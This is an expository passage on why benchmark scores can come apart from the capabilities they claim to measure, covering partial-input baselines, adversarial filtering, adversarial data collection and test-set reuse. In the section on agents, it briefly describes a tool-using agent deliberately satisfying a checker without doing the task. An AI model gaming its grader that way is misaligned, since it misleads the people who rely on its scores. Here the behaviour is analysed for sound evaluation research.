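*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can often do well on popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. The paper argues that these tests measure whether a model can tell a right answer from wrong ones, which is easier than producing the right one. As a remedy, it proposes answer matching, in which a model gets the question without options and writes its own answer. A second language model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as the stored one. On two difficult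 science and knowledge tests, these decisions agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with the graders. Several models also ranked differently under answer matching than under multiple choice.

*Moment-Video* (2026), which tests models on brief events in videos, reports a similar result. Without the video, six models scored 1.3% to 11.0% on questions that required a written answer, and higher on multiple-choice questions. But the two formats used different questions, so the options may not fully explain the difference. Answer matching also cannot stop a model from giving an answer it learned in training, and it does not suit questions such as "Which of the following is not a mammal?", which have no single answer without their options.

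Kołos and colleagues kept multiple choice for part of their Polish test but checked the items as they wrote them. They gave eleven models the picture and the options without the question, and reviewed any item that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. For some of these items they added options or made the wrong answers more plausible, and they turned others into open questions. In a second check, they removed the picture and rewrote or dropped questions that models could still answer.

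Others object that eliminating options isn't necessarily cheating, since a doctor can also reason her way to a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that when models that write out their reasoning succeeded without the question, they often did so by working out what the question must have been. That takes knowledge and inference, and Balepur and colleagues argue that partial-input success is not always a flaw. Their argument relies on the written reasoning accurately showing how the model reached its answer. They tested for that, but such tests cannot rule out that a simpler cue also contributed.

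Whether elimination is legitimate depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Choosing "into the wok" because nobody pours oil on the floor shows some knowledge of cooking, which would be fine in a test of common sense, but it doesn't show whether a model can follow a video. Song and colleagues similarly say that a benchmark meant to test knowledge could be excused from the text-only check. Even then, a score from the options alone is a reason to doubt a claim about knowledge of the question, because a model that must first infer the question may answer correctly without recalling much about the subject.

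### Agents that do nothing

An agent benchmark gives a model a task, such as rebooking a flight or fixing a program, and checks the result. These tasks often have no answer options to guess from and no obvious part to remove, so the simplest equivalent of a partial-input baseline is an agent that takes no action.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. τ-bench checks only whether the airline's database is in the right state at the end. Some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, and for these tasks the right state is an unchanged database. The empty agent therefore passes them without doing anything, just as a good agent passes by looking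 up the rules and refusing the request.

A model can also score well by always giving the same answer if that answer is usually correct. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) audited a test that asks when, during an operation, the surgeon meets each of several safety criteria. Most criteria are never met in a given video. Answering "never met" every time scored 66.4, higher than any trained model. The remedy was to average the accuracy on criteria that are met with the accuracy on criteria that never are. Always answering "never met" then scores 50, because it is right on all of one group and none of the other.

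An agent that does nothing has no strategy, and a model that has learned a cue doesn't need one. Training has linked certain features of the input to certain outputs, and the model would respond the same way if nobody were scoring it. An agent with tools can also satisfy the checker on purpose. It uses information about how its work will be checked to choose an action that will pass, even when the record shows that it hasn't done the task. Both behaviors produce a score without the intended capability, but they need different fixes. Developers can deal with a learned cue by removing it from the data. An agent that tries to satisfy the checker may find another gap after they close the first, so they also have to examine what it did and not only whether it passed.

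SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming agents, had problems with both its checker and contamination. It has 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent gets a problem description and the project's code, and its solution must pass tests that the agent does not see. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having programmers screen the tasks, but announced in February 2026 that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark.

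One reason was faulty hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. The audited tasks were the ones most likely to be faulty, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, are enough to make it hard to compare models that already solve most of the rest.

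The other reason was contamination. The projects and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that leading models from several companies, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some problems. This makes the faulty tests worse than ordinary errors in an answer key, because they can favor models that have memorized the fix. If a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the description, a programmer who solves the problem independently will probably fail, while a model that remembers the original fix can pass. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

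## What happened when benchmarks were rebuilt to remove the cues

When researchers learn that models can pass a benchmark by using a shortcut, they can drop the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, or rebuild it without the cue that the shortcut relies on. Rebuilding it also tests whether the old scores depended on the cue. If they did, models should score lower on the new version, and a model that later does well on it should be more likely to have the intended capability. Lower scores alone are weak evidence that models relied on the cue, because any test gets harder when its makers keep only the questions that models get wrong.

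### Letting a program choose the wrong answers

People wrote the wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test, and the style of those endings gave the answers away. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used wrong endings written by a program. Each of its 113,000 questions gives a caption from a video, the start of the next caption and four ways to finish it. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and a wrong one is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

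Machine-written endings have a style of their own, so Zellers and colleagues selected them by adversarial filtering, which keeps the wrong answers that classifiers find hardest to recognise:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption, and the program picks a few of them as the first set of wrong answers.
2. The program splits the captions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
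3. It trains classifiers on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the other 20%, it looks for generated endings that the classifiers rate below the real one. It swaps two of these for unused endings that the classifiers rate as more likely to be real.
5. It repeats this with new random splits until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The four classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and the order of common words. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then removed gibberish. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best model scored 59%.

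Within months, BERT scored 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why by retraining BERT on damaged versions of the questions, where guessing would give 25%.

| What BERT received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7 |
| Endings only | 74.8 |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4 |

BERT could therefore get most of its score without the caption. Zellers and colleagues then ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never dropped below about 75%, so selecting among those endings could not hide how they differed from human writing. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, it dropped below 30%. The original filter had failed because both its classifiers and the language model that wrote the endings were too weak.

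HellaSwag, the replacement, has 70,000 questions made with GPT as the text generator and BERT-Large as the classifier. Some come from video captions and the rest from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. At first, people got only 60% of the video questions right, because many of the "wrong" endings were sensible. Crowdworkers picked these out for replacement over several rounds. On the final test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

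BERT scored low partly because the filter had selected endings that fooled it. But models not used in the filtering also did badly. One scored 59% on SWAG and 33.3% on HellaSwag. Better evidence about SWAG comes from a BERT model trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSwag. It scored 34.6% overall and 28% on the WikiHow questions, a kind of text that SWAG does not contain. What it had learned from SWAG was little help in predicting what happens next in a how-to article.

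Another experiment suggested that HellaSwag would not stay hard either. Zellers and colleagues made a version of the WikiHow questions with BERT-Base as the filter, and BERT-Large, which is about three times the size, scored 63% on it. So a score on a filtered test depends on how far the model is ahead of the filter, and later models would be further ahead.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010, years before anyone used adversarial filtering on this kind of test, Hector Levesque proposed another way to block shortcuts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes his method, which uses pairs of sentences based on an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators.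 Any cue that does not involve the changed word, such as the order of the two nouns, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it must be wrong for one of them.

Levesque and his collaborators hoped that only a system with common sense could pass the Winograd Schema Challenge. The schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. In a 2016 competition on similar pronoun problems, the best system scored 58%. By 2019, models scored around 90% on variants of the test.

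Pairing does not remove a cue in the changed word itself. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a model can answer by learning which words go together, without understanding the scene. An earlier audit found 37 sentences of this kind, 13.6% of the set. But they explain little of the high scores. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of RoBERTa that scored 89.7% on the whole set and 89.5% without those sentences.

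### AFLite and WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to get the same kind of question in much larger numbers. Crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences on topics drawn at random from WikiHow, and other workers threw out pairs that were ambiguous or that word association could solve. The researchers then applied an algorithm called AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". SWAG's filter replaces wrong answers, whereas AFLite deletes whole questions:

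1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard them. Use the trained network to turn every other question into a list of numbers.
2. Pick 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from those numbers, and test it on the rest. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Score each question by how often the classifiers got it right when it was among the test questions. If 40 classifiers faced a question and 36 were right, its score is 0.9.
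4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below 0.75.
5. Repeat with the remaining questions until fewer than 500 qualify for deletion or fewer than 10,000 are left.

This left 12,282 of about 44,000 questions. In one deleted pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can answer by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey liked. Neither "exciting" nor "dull" reveals the answer on its own, so a search for telltale words, like the one that exposed SNLI's artifacts, would probably miss this cue.

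RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94.0% for people. It had trained on 40,938 questions, including those that AFLite had deleted from the benchmark. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance, but when they trained it on 10,234 questions from the larger set, it scored 74.7%. RoBERTa had evidently learned something from the deleted questions that also worked on the filtered test. Either many cues had survived the filter, or AFLite had deleted questions that were useful for learning the intended capability.

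AFLite also damaged the safeguard in Levesque's design, because it often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the 1,267 development questions but only 71.5% on the 568 that still had a twin, which implies about 84% on the rest. They suspect that the questions without a twin contain more cues. But a pair survived intact only if the filter's classifiers did poorly on both sentences, which would also make the intact pairs harder.

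Some of the surviving questions have plainer faults. Kocijan and colleagues cite one that says a man has anxiety and then asks who had "terrible nerves". Another mentions square tablecloths and asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

### What filtering leaves behind

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that deleting the easy items from a dataset can create a new artifact. If most SNLI hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions and a researcher deletes those contradictions, the remaining hypotheses with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed. The word still helps predict the label, but now it is evidence against contradiction. Deletion can also remove items that test real inference. For example, "animal" is a cue for entailment in SNLI, but a model still has to know that dogs are animals to understand the sentences.

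AFLite partly answers the first objection because it trains new classifiers after each round of deletions. If "no" had begun to signal "not a contradiction", the next classifiers could learn that, and AFLite would delete more items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested AFLite on SNLI, using three networks to turn the sentence pairs into numbers. They then trained and tested RoBERTa on each filtered version.

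| Network used in the filter | RoBERTa, both sentences (%) | RoBERTa, hypothesis only (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| ESIM | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set does not explain the fall, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample the same size as the smallest version. The filter made the cues in the hypotheses much weaker but probably did not remove them all, since a model given only the hypotheses still scored 48.5%. Filtering in repeated rounds brought RoBERTa's score down to 62.6%, compared with 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in a single pass.

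The table also shows how much a filtered score depends on the filter. The same model can score 79%, 71% or 63% on nominally the same task. The human error rate nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%. Le Bras and colleagues calculated this rate from the labels that SNLI's original annotators had given, so the increase suggests that AFLite kept a larger share of the pairs on which people disagree than of the other pairs. They accept that AFLite may also delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

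ImageNet raises the same difficulty. Le Bras and colleagues show that AFLite tended to delete typical photographs of monarch butterflies and keep unusual ones, including one of a cocoon. The best network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5% on the filtered version of ImageNet. The drop may have occurred because the network relied on shortcuts to classify the typical pictures, or equally because unusual pictures like the cocoon are harder to recognise.

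The HANS challenge set gives better evidence that AFLite removes cues that matter, because its items come from a different source. Le Bras and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the HANS items where the three word-matching rules give the wrong answer. This time they used a milder filter, which kept 182,000 SNLI pairs.

| Training data from SNLI | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
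|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 filtered pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

RoBERTa did better on all three rules when trained on a filtered third of the data than when trained on the whole dataset. It was still wrong more often than right on two of them, and filtering made little difference on most of the other tests. With photographs, training on the filtered data worked slightly better than training on a random sample of the same size but much worse than training on the full set.

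Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance the cues across the labels than to delete items. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tried this by weighting the training examples. They estimated P(y|h), the probability of the correct label y given only the hypothesis h, and gave each example a weight of roughly 1/P(y|h). An example labelled contradiction gets a weight of about 1.1 if its hypothesis alone makes that label 90% likely, and a weight of 10 if the hypothesis makes it only 10% likely. The misleading examples then count for as much in total as the ones that fit the cue.

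A full model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.0% to 78.9% with a setting that left a hypothesis-only model close to guessing. Its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on the Easy items but rose from 73.8% to 75.4% on the Hard items. The model gained less than a point on two other inference datasets, so it lost the benefit of the cues without getting much better at inference. A model trained on MultiNLI gained more, from 41.2% to 48.6%, on a test where MultiNLI's cues were misleading.

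### Paying people to fool a model

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues had people search for a model's weaknesses. A crowdworker saw a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The model then labelled the pair, and the worker saw its answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it was wrong, other workers checked whether the original label was correct. The test sets contain only pairs that passed this check.

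In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral.

Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of data, the first against BERT and the other two against groups of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the earlier rounds. They then trained several models on all three rounds together with SNLI, MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset.

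| Model | SNLI (%) | Round 1, against BERT (%) | Round 2, against RoBERTa (%) | Round 3, against RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 91.8 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 71.4 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in 2021 that items chosen because they fool one model reveal more about that model than about the task. The table partly supports this objection, because which model is best at inference depends on the round. RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points in the round that workers wrote to fool BERT, but by less than one point in the rounds they wrote to fool RoBERTa, where XLNet scores highest.

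The objection does not invalidate the whole dataset, however, because the models share many weaknesses. A BERT model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored about 29% on the rounds in which workers wrote examples to fool RoBERTa, below the 33% expected from guessing.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because in rounds 2 and 3 RoBERTa did hardly better with the passage than without it. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the questions are extremely hard, and they point out that RoBERTa learned a good deal from the same training data when they tested it on MultiNLI. But the hypotheses also contain cues, since a model that sees only the hypotheses beats chance by about 10 to 16 points. These cues differ from those in the older datasets, because a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored only 29% to 33% on these rounds. Gururangan and colleagues had predicted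 that new cues would appear in filtered data, though these could also come from the workers' habits.

Training on the new data improved some abilities more than others. In tests designed by other researchers, RoBERTa's accuracy on reasoning about numbers rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy hardly changed on tests that add misleading negations or overlapping words. Workers had used numbers and dates in more than 30% of the examples that Nie and colleagues analysed from the first two rounds, so the model seems to have improved mainly at the kinds of reasoning the workers had chosen to target.

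The workers' success rate is easier to interpret than the test scores, because it includes the sentences that failed to fool the model. Confirmed model errors made up 18.3% of examples in the first round, 8.1% in the second and, on passages of the same kind, 6.9% in the third. Untrained people were finding it harder to fool the models, which suggests real progress. Several of the same researchers later built Dynabench, an online platform where people write questions to try to fool current models, so that a test can keep changing after its release.

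### Changing one detail

Researchers can also repair a test by making small edits to its items. VQA v2's paired pictures and the edited SNLI premises of Srikanth and Rudinger both work this way. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers make similar edits to produce counterfactually augmented data, which researchers can use for training as well as testing. The rest of the item stays the same, so a cue in the unchanged part cannot explain why a model gets both versions right.

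Winograd's sentence pairs already had this property, but researchers had scored each sentence separately. Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both sentences right, which lowered the score expected from guessing from 50% to 25%. With this change, the score of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas and from 71.5% to 58.5% on the WinoGrande pairs.

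Any model's paired score is lower than its single score unless it misses both sentences of every pair in which it makes an error, though Elazar and colleagues present these falls as evidence that the usual scores are inflated. The distribution of the errors is more revealing. On the original schemas, RoBERTa made 28 errors and got 28 of the 136 pairs wrong, so it never missed both sentences of a pair. Because the two sentences have opposite answers, it must have chosen the same noun both times in those 28 pairs.

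| | Winograd schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 136 | 284 |
| Both sentences right | 108 | 166 |
| Same noun chosen both times | 28 | 74 |
| Both sentences wrong | 0 | 44 |

Changing the decisive word had no effect on RoBERTa's answer in about a fifth of the Winograd pairs and a quarter of the WinoGrande pairs. A person who understood the sentences would rarely give the same answer to both. RoBERTa's answer did change in the other pairs, so the word had some influence.

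Elazar and colleagues also used an existing model, RoBERTa, and gave it sentences with parts removed, such as "because it is too large" without the words before it. RoBERTa got 33.9% of the Winograd pairs right from these fragments and 40.4% when they removed only the two nouns. On WinoGrande, the figures were 22.3% and 31.1%. By this measure, AFLite worked, since WinoGrande has weaker cues than the schemas experts wrote by hand.

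They also tested models that had not trained on WinoGrande. The best model got 20.8% of pairs right on WinoGrande, which is no better than chance, but 57.6% on the original schemas and 54.8% on those schemas without the sentences that word association can solve. Their conclusion that all the models performed at random therefore holds only for WinoGrande. Memorisation may account for some of the higher scores on the original schemas, which had been on the web for years.

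### Whether the capability arrived later

WinoGrande stayed hard for about two years. In 2021, UNICORN, a system trained on WinoGrande and other common-sense datasets, scored 91.2%, close to the human score of 94%. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that this happened "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". Their evidence is examples of mistakes by systems of the time, which are a poor guide to later models.

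Large language models have since done well without training on the benchmark's training set. *WinoWhat* (2025), which paraphrases WinoGrande's questions, lists WinoGrande scores of 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4, which received a few worked examples in its prompt. On HellaSwag, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023, about the same as people. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues had extrapolated that reaching human-level accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor unless methods improved.

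These scores are better evidence of the intended capability than BERT's score on SWAG was. BERT needed tens of thousands of SWAG questions to approach human accuracy, and it could have learned from them how the wrong endings differed from the right ones. A model given only a few examples cannot learn much about a dataset's patterns from them.

A model may still have learned the answers to a rebuilt benchmark elsewhere. WinoGrande's test labels are private, so researchers usually report results on the validation set, whose labels are public. Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-3's training data included some of the original Winograd questions. HellaSwag has a further weakness, because the right ending to a WikiHow question is the next passage of a public web page, while a program wrote the wrong endings, which appear in no article. A model could therefore recognise the right ending without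 having seen the benchmark.

A 2018 language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many make no sense. In one, a bearded man on camera rubs someone's face, which then "leads into another man playing another person's flute". BERT could not reliably tell such text from human writing, but a model that writes fluently probably can. A model today may therefore score well on HellaSwag by recognising incoherent text, which takes less common sense than predicting what a person will do next.

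## How an operational definition comes apart from its concept

HellaSwag's questions have stayed the same since 2019, but a fluent modern model may pass them in a way that BERT could not. A score can also fail to reflect the intended capability for other reasons. The items may never have matched the concept, researchers may reuse a test until their models fit its particular items, or people may read more into a score than the test's makers did. Each problem needs a different remedy, so it matters which one the evidence supports.

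### Gaps present at release

Even when it came out in 2015, SNLI did not match the concept it was meant to measure. The data already contained the word patterns that let a classifier score 67% without the premise, and Naive Bayes, a method decades older than SNLI, can exploit them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words go with contradictions in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. Negation was one of the cues that gave away SNLI's answers, so SNLI differed from ordinary language in a way that classifiers could exploit.

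"Mismatch" would be a more accurate word than "drift" for the gap between score and capability in SNLI. "Drift" covers SNLI if it means any such gap, but the word suggests movement, and neither the dataset's sentences nor the meaning of inference changed after 2015. SWAG is closer to real drift, because its endings fooled the classifiers of early 2018 but not BERT, which came later. The distinction matters in practice because a team can look for a mismatch before it publishes a dataset, but no check at release can rule out a gap that depends on later models.

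A benchmark can easily fail to match its concept when people choose its items for convenience. Raji and colleagues describe how this happened with GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English tasks. Its makers gathered 30 proposals from colleagues and dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. This left nine tasks that no theory of language understanding would produce as a list: two on single sentences, three on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. ImageNet has a similar problem with geography. About 45% of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India.

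Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed relied partly on convenience sampling (using whatever items are at hand). They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

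Researchers usually justify a new method by beating the best earlier score, as Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, so they reuse popular test sets repeatedly. In theory, this should inflate scores. If a team tries a hundred settings and keeps the one with the highest score, part of its lead is luck with those particular images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period and gave crowdworkers the original instructions. They collected 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then tested models from about a decade of research.

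They split the difference between a model's error on the old test S and its error on the new test S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_D is the error the model would make on unlimited images from the original source, and L_D′ is the same error for the new source. The first bracket is the effect of fitting models to the old test images, the second is the difference between the two sources, and the third is chance in drawing the new sample. Chance accounts for only about one point in either direction on the new ImageNet test, so the larger drops must come from the first two brackets.

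| Benchmark | Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | A basic ResNet | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues argue that fitting to the old test would instead have shrunk later models' lead over earlier ones on the new images, because the later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images.

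Percentages make the later models look somewhat better than they should. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's did not quite double. Recht and colleagues got a better fit when they converted each accuracy to a position on a bell curve. Converting the table's percentages this way gives a fall of about 0.45 standard deviations for both the best and the weakest CIFAR-10 model. The new test therefore seems to be harder by about the same amount for old and new models, so there is still no sign that the later ones gained by fitting the old images.

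The explanation could still hold if reusing a test inflated every model's score by the same amount, old models included, because the ranking and the pattern of gains would then look the same. Recht and colleagues accept that their experiment can't exclude this, but they suggest two reasons why reuse may do little harm. Researchers may take notice of a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test images. The models they try may also be too similar to fit those images in very different ways.

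The choice of images had a large effect. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many crowdworkers had agreed that a picture showed its category.

| Version of the new test | Workers who selected the average picture (%) | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73 | −11.8 |
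| Every picture selected by at least 70% | 85 | −3.2 |
| The most often selected pictures | 93 | +2.1 |

Average accuracy differs by 14 points across the three versions, even though the researchers removed incorrect pictures from all of them. That difference is about as large as the whole range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The concept of object recognition doesn't specify how obvious the object in a test picture should be. The drop on the new test is therefore better evidence of how much a score depends on which pictures are sampled than of damage from reusing the old test.

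*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) qualifies this good news about progress by comparing ImageNet scores with accuracy on a new, more careful set of labels for the same pictures. Among the weaker half of the models, the two rose together with a slope of 0.86, but the link weakened among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Late gains on ImageNet evidently reflected less real improvement than early ones. Reuse of the test set need not be the cause, because the training labels have the same faults and models can learn them.

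Both studies cover image classifiers with known training data. Large language models can fit a test much more directly, by training on its published items, so the ImageNet results offer little reassurance about language models.

### Claims that outgrow the test

People can also start using a score to support a bigger claim than before, even if the data and models haven't changed. Poliak and colleagues quote two such claims about natural language inference, both from 2017. Yoav Goldberg suggested that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". Nangia and colleagues wrote that a system has to handle "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding" to do well at it.

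Goldberg's claim is about the task in the abstract, and it may well be true, since someone who could judge every possible inference would have to understand a great deal. But it doesn't apply to a model that scores 90% on SNLI. Nangia and colleagues require only that a system performs well, which makes their claim much easier to apply to a score and to refute. The hypothesis-only models performed well on SNLI compared with chance, yet they handled almost none of that complexity.

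Raji and colleagues cite a January 2021 statement by Microsoft that its model DeBERTa had reached "an important milestone toward general AI" by passing the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. SuperGLUE consists of eight English tasks, four of which are question answering.

These quotations show that people made broad claims, but they are weak evidence that claims usually widen with time, because nobody has counted them year by year. ImageNet's and GLUE's makers also used sweeping language from the start, so those claims were too broad at release. Raji and colleagues contrast this with the speech recognition and translation contests of the 1980s, whose tests were close to the job the sponsors wanted done. They also borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, in which 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms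 to eat. Averaging the scores on those two tasks gives a number that doesn't describe performance on either one.

### When someone else takes the test

Human exams work partly because people who misunderstand a subject tend to make predictable mistakes, so a few well-chosen questions can catch most of the usual misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these questions are a valid test of a model only if it misunderstands the subject in the same ways people do. Otherwise, the model can answer them all correctly and still lack the concept. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and found high rates of potemkins when it tested models on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Its results are for models from 2025 or earlier, but the argument applies to any model that takes a test written for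 people.

Models also differ in how well they have been prepared for a benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. When the models were tested directly, the rankings disagreed considerably. The researchers then gave every model the same preparation, training it on one example from the benchmark and using reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. After that, the rankings agreed much more closely.

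This suggests that part of a raw score reflects familiarity with a kind of question. It does not show that the later ranking measures mathematical ability, because two similar tests can also agree when they share a shortcut. The evidence that a change of test-takers matters is fairly strong, though, since SWAG's filter also left cues that BERT could detect but weak classifiers could not.

### Competency problems

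Researchers need a way to tell a faulty cue from useful information before they can say that a dataset fails to match its concept. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict rule in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature helps to predict the label, so p(y | x_i) is the same for every label y, whichever feature x_i is present. For text, they mostly treat each word as a feature.

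Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It appears mostly in positive reviews, so a company sorting reviews should use it as a cue. But a competent speaker also understands "not amazing" and sarcasm, and a test of that competence should not let a model succeed by spotting the word. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a test of language understanding.

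Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how people introduce such correlations. Suppose a writer thinks of examples in which "amazing" is equally often positive and negative, but discards a negative one with probability r and tries again. All the positive examples survive, along with a share 1 − r of the negative ones. The positive share of what remains is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, it is 56%, and collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't change that. Adding writers helps only if their habits differ, and instructions that prime all the writers the same way make their habits alike.

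To find these words in a real dataset, Gardner and colleagues use a z-test. It measures how far a word's share of one label lies from chance, in units of the variation expected from sampling:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected by chance and n is the number of times the word occurs. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. If a word occurs 100 times and has one label 60% of the time, z is (0.600 − 0.333) / 0.0471, or about 5.7. If a word occurs 10,000 times and has one label 35% of the time, z is (0.350 − 0.333) / 0.00471, or about 3.5. The table adds the two SNLI words for which Poliak and colleagues give counts.

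| Word | Occurrences | Share with one label (%) | Ratio to chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, uncommon word | 100 | 60 | 1.80 | 5.7 |
| Invented example, common word | 10,000 | 35 | 1.05 | 3.5 |
| "sleeping" | 108 | 88 | 2.64 | 12.0 |
| "Nobody" | 52 | 100 | 3.00 | 10.2 |

The test puts "sleeping" above "Nobody", as Gururangan and colleagues' adjusted measure did, but without the arbitrary step of adding 100 to every count.

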